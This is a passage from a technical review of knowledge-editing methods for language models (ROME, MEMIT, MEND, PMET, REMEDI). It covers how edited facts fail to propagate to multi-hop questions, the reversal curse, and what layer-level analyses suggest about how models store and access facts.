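| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
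| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

In the first compositional kind, the model has to use the edited fact to get from Prince to his new sibling, Carminowe, and then recall something about Carminowe. In the second, it has to get from the record label to Prince and then use the edited fact to answer with Carminowe.

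Cohen and colleagues count only edits that succeeded, and only questions for which the model knew the relevant facts beforehand, so neither failed edits nor missing knowledge can explain a low score. An answer counts as right if the correct name appears anywhere in the model's next 20 tokens. The table gives the percentage of right answers for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of edits. MEND is an editing method that trains a separate network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change.

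| Kind of consequence | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Compositionality I | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Compositionality II | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The last row shows that after a ROME edit, the model lost more than 60% of the other facts it had known about the subject. *Relation Also Knows* reports similar damage.

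Subject aliasing was much easier, with at least 86.8% right for every method and model. An alias such as "Prince Roger Nelson" contains the original name, so the two keys may overlap more than those for "the Eiffel Tower" and "the Iron Lady", where an edit to the first need not reach the second.

Larger models did somewhat better. On the random subjects, ROME averaged 48.8% in GPT-J and 48.7% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, but 58.3% in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. These averages include subject aliasing, so they overstate how well the edits propagated.

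Averages can also hide large differences between kinds of question. MEMIT averaged about 49% in GPT-2 XL on both random and popular subjects, but its score for logical generalisation was 58.4% on random subjects and only 6.7% on popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular subjects have more related facts to update. The preservation score rose from 20% on random subjects to 100% on popular ones, but the benchmark has only about one preservation question for every two edits, so a few answers can change that score a lot.

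The researchers also read 200 wrong answers from each of three models after ROME edits. Only 20 to 27% were the original answer. In 31 to 45% of cases the model gave no real answer, with text such as "unknown", and the rest were wrong names or unrelated text. Most failures were therefore not simply the old fact surviving. (Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, generally gave better results.)

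### Chains of two to four facts

MQuAKE includes chains of more than two facts and can change several facts in one chain. In one example, Zhong and colleagues make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. They then ask which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered in. The answer was Emeryville, where Pixar is based, and should now be Beijing, because Watt worked for the university.

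Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact separately. They asked each question in three wordings and counted it as right if the model answered any of them correctly. Even so, unedited GPT-J got only 40.5% right. Much of the difficulty of combining facts therefore exists before any edit, so 40.5% is a fairer standard for the edited model than 100%.

The edited models still fell far below it, with ROME at 7.4%, MEMIT at 7.0% and MEND at 8.0%. Forgetting single facts can't explain this, because after ROME edits GPT-J could recall every fact in the new chain, edited or not, for 84.6% of the questions.

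Results were better when the prompt contained worked examples with each intermediate fact written out, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives GPT-J's percentage of right answers by length of chain. For the unedited model, the right answer is the original one.

| | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 39.5 | 31.1 | 52.4 |
| ROME | 37.3 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
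| MEMIT | 23.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| MEND | 11.3 | 13.4 | 9.6 |

On two-fact questions, ROME almost matched the unedited model. Once the model has written "James Watt", the next step is an ordinary question about a subject named in the text. The result suggests that the edited fact is often available, but that the model has trouble using it without writing it down. Results were much worse on longer chains, partly because they tend to contain more edits, and each edit can fail.

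A second set of questions uses real changes, such as new heads of government, with one edit per question. After editing with ROME, GPT-J recalled all of these facts but answered only 0.3% of the chained questions, or 11.3% when given worked examples. The failure is therefore not limited to strange facts, such as a Scottish engineer creating a Pixar film.

### First or last in the chain

These averages mix questions in which the edited fact comes first with questions in which it comes last. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates the two, using the example of an edit that moves Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. To name the mayor of Spain's capital, the model must use the edited fact first and then recall Hartford's mayor. To name the capital of the country where Barcelona is, it must first identify the country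 as Spain and then use the edited fact to answer "Hartford."

The second question is much harder, even though its answer is the word that the edit inserted. Zhang and colleagues edited GPT-J with PMET, a locate-and-edit method that changes early MLP blocks. The edited model answered 64.3% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact came first, and 2.9% when it came last.

They also report a null baseline for 3,000 MQuAKE questions, which is how often the unedited model already gave the new answer. These questions include longer chains, some with several edits, which helps explain the lower scores. All figures are percentages.

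| Position of edited fact | New answer, before edit | New answer, after edit | Old answer, before edit | Old answer, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 12.1 | 38.4 | 23.6 |
| Middle | 16.9 | 16.1 | 35.9 | 35.7 |
| Last | 7.0 | 6.5 | 44.3 | 41.9 |

When the edited fact came in the middle or at the end, editing didn't raise the score above the null baseline, and the model kept giving the old answer almost as often as before.

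This makes sense if the edit depends on the subject's name. PMET's change takes effect when an early MLP block processes "Spain", but the question about Barcelona never mentions Spain. The model has to infer the country, and it does so only after the edited layers.

To see when this happens, Zhang and colleagues converted the residual stream at the last token of unedited GPT-J into word scores after each layer. The bridge entity was strongest in layers 15 to 17 and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. When they lowered the bridge entity's score in layers 17 to 19, the final answer became less probable, while lowering an unrelated word's score had no clear effect. They conclude that the model looks up the second fact in later MLP blocks, which the edit left unchanged. A similar test on those blocks is less convincing because they measured its effect in the output of the same block they had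 altered, with no further computation in between.

Editing the later blocks is a better test. Zhang and colleagues did this with a second edit, using a prompt that refers to the subject indirectly, like the question about Barcelona. The score for edited facts at the end of a chain rose from 6.5% to 33.4%. On a smaller set of questions of all kinds, using the indirect prompt to edit later blocks gave 28.4%, while using it on early blocks gave 15.1%, about the same as PMET alone (15.9%). The layer clearly matters, although the indirect prompts came from the same collection of facts as the test questions, which may have raised the scores.

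RippleEdits doesn't show the same contrast. One of its two kinds of compositional question puts the edited fact first and the other puts it last, but ROME scored almost the same on both in GPT-2 XL (37.9% and 37.7%). The scoring may be one reason. When the edited fact comes last, a model that tends to produce the new object whatever the question will often be right by accident, especially if the name counts as correct anywhere in 20 tokens. The models and the selection of questions also differ, so it isn't clear how much each of these differences contributes.

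### ROME at different depths

If a fact's position in the chain determines which layer the model uses it in, moving the edit to another layer should help one kind of question and harm the other. He and colleagues tested this by applying ROME to different layers of GPT-J. They used 240 two-hop questions with the edited fact first and 359 with it last, and prompted the model to answer directly. In the table, "Reworded" means a rephrased question about the edited fact alone, and all figures are percentages.

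| Layers edited | Reworded, fact first | Two-hop, fact first | Reworded, fact last | Two-hop, fact last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

Edits to early layers worked better for facts at the start of a chain, and edits to late layers worked better for facts at the end. Suppose an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world, and the model is asked which country the tallest building is in. An edit at layer 20 supplies "Eiffel Tower" when the model has few layers left to look up that the tower is in France.

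Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found this problem in unedited models and call it "hopping too late". A model may identify the bridge entity only in layers after those that could supply the next fact. For up to 66% of the wrong answers, they found some pair of layers where copying a vector from the later layer back into the earlier one corrected the answer.

Late edits also generalise poorly to new wordings, because an edit weakens as the subject's key in the new wording becomes less similar to its key in the original prompt. He and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between these keys fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

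Dividing each two-hop score by the score for rewordings roughly separates the two problems. For facts at the end of a chain, this ratio rises from about 5% for edits at layer 5 to 36% at layer 20. The late edits are much better placed for these questions than one would judge from their raw score of 10.0%, but the model often fails to retrieve them.

The third problem is that an edited model may give the new object as its answer regardless of the question. Asked for the country of the tallest building, it may answer "Eiffel Tower". He and colleagues measured this by removing the new object from the possible answers and checking whether the correct answer then ranked first. For edits at layer 5, this raised the number of correct answers from 85 to 121, the same number as for the unedited model. (These counts are higher than the percentages in the table imply, so the scoring probably differed.)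 The edited model had apparently computed many of the correct answers but ranked the object inserted by ROME above them.

In 46% of cases, the old answer was still among the model's ten most probable tokens after the edit. This fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit overrides the old fact without removing it.

### Six copies of the same fact

No single layer suits both kinds of question, so He and colleagues used ROME to insert the same fact at several layers, editing each one separately and then combining the edited layers in one model. With six edited layers, the average two-hop score rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. This gain of 15.5 percentage points was the largest among the combinations they tried, although the abstract describes it as a minimum.

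The entire gain came from facts at the end of a chain, where the score rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. For facts at the start, the score fell from 28.3% to 23.3%, because the extra copies made the model even more likely to answer with the new object.

The side effects were large. In a test on 100 CounterFact edits, the score for neighbouring subjects fell from 76.3 to 17.0, and the fluency score, which is low when text is repetitive, fell from 620.9 to 289.8. The model also got worse at the unedited half of the two-hop questions. When the edited fact came last, accuracy on the first fact fell from 74.9% to 50.1%.

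These side effects make the main gain hard to interpret. When the edited fact comes last in the chain, the new object is the right answer, so a model that gives the new object too often will score well without joining any facts. He et al. could have tested for this with two-hop questions that use the same relation but lead to a different subject, since an edited model that followed the chain would keep its old answers to them.

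### The parts that join two facts

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, looked for all the components that a model uses to join two facts. They worked with GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They paired each question with one about another subject, for example replacing the coach Fernando Santos with the footballer Lionel Messi, and used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the difference in the answer. The strongest connections form a circuit, a small part of the network that is responsible for most of the model's performance on a task.

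Across 100 two-hop questions, the important components fell into three groups. The first was mostly MLP blocks in layers 0 to 10, where earlier research located the recall of single facts. The second was MLP blocks around layers 17 to 22, and the third included both attention and MLP blocks in layers 29 to 35. The attention heads that mainly helped recover the bridge entity tended to come before those that mainly helped produce the final answer.

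Zhao and colleagues also compared a two-hop question about the game *Crysis 2* with a direct question about its developer, Crytek. Answering the direct question requires only the second fact. The components that the model used only for the two-hop question were mostly in the middle and late layers, so an editing method guided by the direct question would miss them. This is one example, but it agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-J by other methods.

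In GPT-2 XL, ROME's accuracy was 61.5% on single facts but only 12.5% on chains of facts. In a separate test on GPT-2 Large, Zhao and colleagues trained different parts of the network on the new facts. Updating only the MLP blocks gave 58.9% on single facts and 26.0% on chains, while updating the circuit, which includes attention, gave 73.2% and 67.7%. This suggests that changing the part of the network that stores a fact isn't enough if the parts that carry it to the next step stay the same. But the researchers found the circuits using prompts that already joined the facts in question, so their method used information about the chain that ROME lacked.

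### Facts with similar gradients

All these explanations concern where in the network an edit takes place. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, instead try to predict which other answers an edit will change. For a fact with question $q_x$ and answer $a_x$, the gradient of the answer's probability shows how a small change to each weight would affect it. Their measure, GradSim, compares this gradient with that of a related fact:

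$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. If an edit moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ along the gradient for $x$, the probability of $a_y$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x) \cdot \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)$$

The edit makes both answers more probable when the two gradients point the same way, and has almost no effect on the second fact when they are at right angles. Because ROME and MEMIT follow the gradient less directly, this is only a reason to expect a connection.

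Qin and colleagues tested the connection on RippleEdits, using both methods on GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The correlation between GradSim and how well an edit reached the answers that should change was as high as 0.85.

Gradients reflect how the model stores facts, which need not match how the facts are logically related. Suppose an edit makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. The gradients for "is a citizen of" and "is not a citizen of" are very similar, so the edit makes "Syria" more probable after both phrases. This could explain the negation failures that Liu, Xu and colleagues measured. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the edited model often answers "Syria", whose gradient is closer to the edit's gradient than that of the correct answer, "Arabic". Gradients for the same fact in Chinese and English mostly had near-zero similarity, and edits in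 one language rarely carried over to the other.

GradSim was less useful for predicting side effects. On the preservation and relation specificity questions, where answers should stay the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in probability. They take this as confirmation that the measure is specific to propagation. But if shared gradients carried an edit from one fact to another, we would expect them to carry unwanted changes too.

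Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) claim in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* that unwanted changes fall mainly on facts whose embeddings (the vectors that represent them) resemble those of the edited fact. Their results for ROME give this little support. After 50 edits to scattered facts, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 981 on the most similar facts and by 995 on facts with no such link to the edits, so the damage seems to have been general by then.

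Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown correlation, not causation. Their data also form two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each one. A stronger test would be to train a model so that two facts have more similar gradients, then check whether an edit to one reaches the other more often.

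## Whether unedited language models derive facts or store each one

Unedited models also get many of these questions wrong. GPT-J failed most of the MQuAKE questions before any edit, although it knew every fact in the chains. The trouble may therefore lie less with ROME and its successors than with how language models hold facts in the first place. The argument for this view has four steps:

1. If a model kept its facts in one shared structure, training on "A is B" would teach it to answer "Who is B?", and a model that could get from A to B and from B to C could also get from A to C.
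2. Language models often do neither.
3. They must therefore store each fact separately for each direction and each use.
4. An edit rewrites one of these entries, so it can't reach the others.

Experiments strongly support the second step. The third is harder to establish, because a model whose facts were connected would fail in the same way if it couldn't use the connections.

### Tom Cruise's mother

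GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same imbalance among 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 identified a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as correct.

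Questions about real people don't establish the cause. Sentences that begin with the parent may be rare in GPT-4's training text, and the model may have learned to withhold details about private individuals. So the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, with the name and description always in the same order. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, answered exactly right.

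| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model could score near zero and still have partly learned the facts, so the researchers compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same data. They found no significant difference at any of four model sizes. Training on more facts and more wordings didn't help, and neither did adding other facts that appeared in both orders.

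*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) counts a swap of A and B as a valid reversal only if the original fact supports it under the inverse relation. For example, "Paris is a city" can't be validly reversed, because "a city" doesn't identify Paris. The invented facts avoid this problem because each description was meant to fit only one person.

ROME edits also work in only one direction, but since ordinary training has the same limit, this isn't a special weakness of locate-and-edit methods.

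### Where Russ's spouse was born

Balesni, Korbak and Evans also tested chaining with invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). They made up 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing.

They fine-tuned four models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and GPT-4o, on the separate facts in every chain. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models the task. For the other 243, the models saw only the two separate facts, in different documents. The models then had to answer questions like "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" without writing anything else first.

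All four models did no better than chance, although they had learned the separate facts and did well when they could write out their reasoning. Throughout training, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, assigned the right city about the same probability as a randomly chosen answer.

One possible reason is that these models, too, identify "Hay" only after the layers that could supply the city. But if facts were stored in random layers, this would block only about half the chains. Balesni and colleagues tested this directly by training the marriages into roughly the first 12 of Llama 3's 32 layers and the birthplaces into the next 12, but accuracy stayed at chance. They then rewarded the model for representing "Hay" internally while it processed "Russ's spouse". This worked on the training chains but not on new ones.

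Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that the failure also occurs outside fine-tuning, in models trained from scratch. They trained models on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had one friend and one enemy. The models got about 97% of single facts right but answered almost no two-hop questions correctly. Increasing their size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference, though even the largest is small by current standards.

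### Right answers without a chain

Models do much better on chains of real facts, but they may get some answers right without chaining the facts. Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It could answer "United States" without working out the year, because the country's name often appears near hers.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The best models still combined 80% of the facts they knew when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. These results don't fit a model that stores every answer separately, which should have failed with countries too, or one that keeps all its facts in a single shared structure, which should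 have succeeded with years.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) filtered chains from Wikidata less strictly in *ImplicitHop*. They discarded a chain if Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in it, or if an earlier name gave away a later one. Two entities with no link in Wikidata can still appear together in text. They asked only about facts the model knew, with written reasoning switched off. Open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions, but at most 12% of questions that chained four or more facts.

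When language models fail to combine facts, they often give the intermediate answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three unedited models with 1 to 2 billion parameters recalled nearly every fact in 20 chains but correctly answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. He et al. saw the same error after ROME edits. The error evidently occurs without editing, though editing may make it worse.

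Models don't always seem to work step by step when they answer longer questions correctly, either. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied MQuAKE questions that Llama 3 answered correctly. In chains of four facts, they could decode the final answer from the activations at about layer 4 on average, but the first bridge entity only at about layer 6. A model that worked strictly step by step would have to reach the first bridge entity before the final answer.

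They propose that early layers recall many related entities at once and later attention blocks select among them. They saw no such inversion in two-hop questions, so models may still answer those with one lookup after another, as is usually assumed.

### The same facts in the prompt

Both failures largely disappear when the facts are in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models of all sizes one of the invented statements and asked for it in reverse, the models got 97 to 100% right. In *ImplicitHop*, the three models answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt contained the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains. They got at least 94% right when the questions required three facts.

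These models can therefore draw the inferences when the facts are in the prompt, but they have trouble when the facts have to come from their weights. Their success with prompts doesn't show that the weights hold those facts in a connected form, because a model's attention blocks can read both sentences directly from the prompt, without looking anything up in its MLP blocks. Othello-GPT has the same advantage, since the moves in its prompt determine the whole board.

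Language models have a limited ability to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. The models in *ImplicitHop* also received random networks of 50 to 60 points as lists of connections. They could name a neighbour of a given point 99 to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40% of the time. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models tend to guess when the prompt also contains distracting premises.

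*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a worse failure on a question that looks very easy. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and states that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must then give the birth year of one of the second three. No model reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training.

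A model won't necessarily combine two facts that appear in the same prompt, so it has to learn to do this in training as well. Guo and colleagues watched this skill appear in a three-layer transformer, which guessed for a long time before its accuracy suddenly rose to 100%.

### What a fact has to have been used for

If models stored every fact in isolation, training on some chains of facts should not help them with new ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested this with an eight-layer transformer and invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some also appeared in two-hop questions. They then tested the model on four kinds of new two-hop questions.

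| First fact also seen in chains? | Second fact also seen in chains? | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Rises to 100% with long training |
| No | Yes | Improves later in training |
| Yes | No | Stays near chance |
| No | No | Stays near chance |

The model memorised its training questions quickly and learned to combine facts only much later. It could then chain pairs of facts that it had never seen together, so it wasn't relying on a stored answer for each question. But this worked only if the training data had included the second fact as the second step of some other chain.

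Karmim and colleagues found a similar limit in ordinary sentences. They added two-hop statements to the training text for only some of their invented people. With the best mix of formats, the models correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about these people, including those left out of the later training on questions. For the others, accuracy stayed at 1 to 2% with every format. The 76% may overstate how much the models derive, since a two-hop statement can give them the combined fact directly. Karmim and colleagues think the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

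The need for practice with the second fact may also explain a puzzling result from Balesni and colleagues. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on invented facts about real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked for a real fact about, in this case, her favorite language. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. It knew only about 65% of the real facts, so it correctly answered roughly three in ten of the questions for which it knew both facts.

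Balesni and colleagues don't explain why one real fact makes such a difference. In their successful chains, the new fact always came first and the familiar one second, the order that also worked for Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Many sentences in the pretraining text probably use a well-known fact about Scala as their second step, although nobody has checked this. Similarly, GPT-J edited with PMET did far better on two-hop questions when the edited fact came first.

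Models also chained two facts more easily when Balesni and colleagues put both in the same training document. This is weaker evidence that a model can combine facts, because training on "Russ" and "Showing" together may teach it to link the two directly, without combining the facts.

### One person, two representations

The training objective offers a simple explanation for the reversal curse. A standard language model learns to predict each word from the words before it. When it trains on "A is B", the update makes B more probable after A. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but the objective doesn't require the update to add information about A to the representation of B.

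Results from models with other training objectives support this. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which learns to fill in missing stretches of text. On reversed questions, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. A change to Llama's fine-tuning raised its score by about 70 points.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced the problem by also training on reversed text, with names kept intact. They argue that collecting more text won't solve it, because most facts are rare and many will never appear in both orders.

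*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that the curse arises because a model represents the same person or thing inconsistently, depending on whether it is reading the name or predicting it, and because its representations of different things are entangled. Models designed around this idea could break the curse, but they had to be given the position of each name in the text in advance.

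An inconsistent representation would also explain failures to chain facts. In a two-hop question, the bridge entity is the result of one lookup and the starting point of the next. Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" produces a representation that is suited to outputting the word "Hay" but that the model may be unable to use to look up where Hay was born. If the model writes "Hay" down first, it avoids the problem because it then reads the name as an ordinary word.

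Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for this mismatch inside their small transformer. At layer 5, where the bridge entity in two-hop questions was clearest, they replaced its vector with one for the same entity from an unrelated fact and checked whether the model still answered correctly. Early in training, it usually didn't. The model began to answer correctly despite the replacement at about the time it began to answer new two-hop questions, so by then it represented the entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it.

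A consistent bridge wasn't enough if the model had seen the second fact only on its own. In that case, the lower layers have already found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers just have to turn it into an output. The researchers confirmed this by fitting a single matrix $W$ to predict the final vector at the relation's position from the one at layer 5:

$$h^{(\text{final})} \approx W\,h^{(5)}$$

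The fit was nearly perfect for single facts but much worse for two-hop questions, which require the upper layers to combine the bridge entity with another relation. Training on single facts never trains those layers to do this.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the model in two ways. First, they trained only the upper layers to look up the neglected facts from vectors instead of words, without using any two-hop questions in this training. This greatly improved accuracy on the two kinds of question that had failed. Second, they made the upper and lower halves of the network share weights and passed the activations through twice, so the second lookup could use the same layers as the first. With this change, the model could answer all four kinds of question. These results are strong evidence that, in this small model, the facts were present but the upper layers couldn't reach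 them.

But a remedy can raise accuracy without teaching a model to combine facts. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a remedy that trains the model to map each bridge entity to itself. The researchers who proposed it think the model learns a direct route from the subject to the answer instead of taking two real steps.

### Five steps without writing any down

The largest current models can combine more facts than these experiments suggest. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without ...*, wrote 24 questions and told two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, to answer them immediately. The interface reported no hidden reasoning in any of the 540 answers from each model.

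Four of the questions ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. They identify the inventor through an airport named after him, and each describes the airport less directly than the one before. The table shows how accuracy changed across the series.

| City that the airport serves | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
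| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The national capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Albert Einstein's birthplace" in place of "Ulm" | 20% | 0% |

The training text is unlikely to contain the answers to such odd questions, so Astra is probably deriving at least some of them. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps, compared with two or three for Sol. But the test was informal and had only 24 questions, and Astra may sometimes reach an answer without taking every step. The ability is also fragile, since adding one more well-known fact cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20% (last row).

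Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer, which sends its activations through some layers more than once, and suspects that the repeated passes give it more chances to retrieve facts. The results of Zhang, Wang and colleagues make that plausible, but Astra and Sol may differ in many other ways. *ImplicitHop* found no comparable jump among open models, even though the largest had 2.8 trillion parameters.

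### Storage or access

The case for separate storage is strongest for the two directions of a fact, from name to description and from description to name. When GPT-3 was trained only on sentences that put the name first and then prompted with the description, it gave the right name no more probability than a random one. A researcher who wants an edit to hold both ways should expect to make it once in each direction.

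Failures to chain facts look more like a problem of access. The models that couldn't say directly where Russ's spouse was born could usually answer after writing down "Hay", and they used the same stored facts both times. They needed a usable representation of Hay, the bridge entity, rather than a separate entry for the combined question. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports a similar result in models fine-tuned on changed facts, where correcting the representation of the bridge entity restored much of the lost accuracy.

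Models probably also store some combined answers. Balesni and colleagues cite research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found circuits for real two-step lookups alongside circuits for shortcuts. A model could likewise derive the Eiffel Tower's country from its city and also store the country separately. Editing the city would then change only one source of the answer, and the result would depend on which source was stronger.

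The fourth step of the argument is therefore too strong. An edit can change other answers when the model derives them, but this depends on how well the model can already chain facts. Shi tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Before any change, they correctly answered 51 to 55% of two-hop questions whose separate facts they knew. After fine-tuning had replaced the first fact, they correctly answered about 30%. Much of the failure predated the edit, but the new fact was also harder to use than the one it replaced. After the change, Qwen2.5 correctly answered only 37% of the chains it had originally got right.

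## Editing activations instead of weights in language models

An Othello edit changes a game model's activations, while a ROME edit changes a language model's weights, so the difference in results could come from the model or from the kind of edit. Researchers can separate the two by changing a language model's activations during a single run, as they do with Othello-GPT. If the model's answers to related questions then change to match the edited fact, weight edits are probably responsible for much of the trouble with facts. Otherwise, the cause more likely lies in the language model itself.

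### Two empty beakers

A short text about a changing situation is the closest thing in language to a game of Othello, because the prompt determines the state. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used texts about beakers of coloured liquid. Each text lists the contents of every beaker, then gives a series of instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, BART and T5, to predict the next instruction. In both models, an encoder turns the whole text into vectors and a decoder generates new text from those vectors.

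A linear probe could partly decode a beaker's current contents from the vectors for its opening description, such as "the second beaker has 2 green". Those vectors can reflect later events because the encoder lets each word attend to the words after it. For T5, the probe was right for 75.5% of beakers, compared with 62.7% for guessing that nothing had changed. It got every beaker right in only 14.3% of texts, so these vectors are a much less reliable record than the board in Othello-GPT.

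The researchers wrote pairs of texts with the same opening, one ending by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. They encoded both texts, then replaced the first text's vectors for the second beaker with those from the other text. No real text had produced this combination of vectors, but it should represent both beakers as empty. A model that relies on it shouldn't generate an instruction to drain, pour or mix either one. The table gives the percentage of generated instructions that were possible with both beakers empty.

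| Vectors given to the decoder | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| First text, unedited | 20.4 | 37.9 |
| Second text, unedited | 16.1 | 29.1 |
| First text, with the second beaker's vectors replaced | 57.7 | 75.4 |

The models also make mistakes without any edit. When the text really had drained a beaker, 93.0% of T5's instructions were possible for the first beaker and 87.2% for the second. If mistakes about the two beakers were independent, about 81% of instructions would be possible for both, so the 75.4% for T5's edits is close to the best one could expect. BART's edits fell well short of the 84% that the same calculation gives.

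An activation edit can therefore carry through in a language model when the prompt supplies the state. But the fine-tuning task resembled a simple game, and the test covered only one consequence of the edit, that nobody can use an empty beaker.

### Leonhard Euler, composer of operas

Facts that a model learned in training are a harder case. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, designed an activation edit for them called REMEDI. It changes a single vector, at the last token of the subject's name and at one layer:

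$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

Here $h_{\text{entity}}$ is the original vector, and $h_{\text{attr}}$ is the average of the model's activations for a phrase that states the new attribute, such as "plays the oboe". The researchers trained the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ on 5,000 examples and reused them for new edits. The training made suitable continuations more probable (such as "the concert hall" after "John went to work at") and the old ones less probable. It also penalised changes to the predictions in between.

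The table compares REMEDI, ROME, and stating the new fact at the start of the prompt, all tested on CounterFact with GPT-J. The last column shows how similar the model's descriptions of the subject are before and after the edit.

| | New fact preferred | Neighbours unchanged | Similarity of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 24.8 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 27.0 |
| Fact in the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 40.5 |

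REMEDI scores perfectly on neighbours because each edit applies to only one run. When the prompt is about the Louvre, the researcher doesn't edit anything, so an edit to the Eiffel Tower can't interfere. But REMEDI's edits still changed other facts about the same subject, about as much as ROME's did. After an edit that made opera Leonhard Euler's field, GPT-J described the Swiss mathematician as a composer born in Venice.

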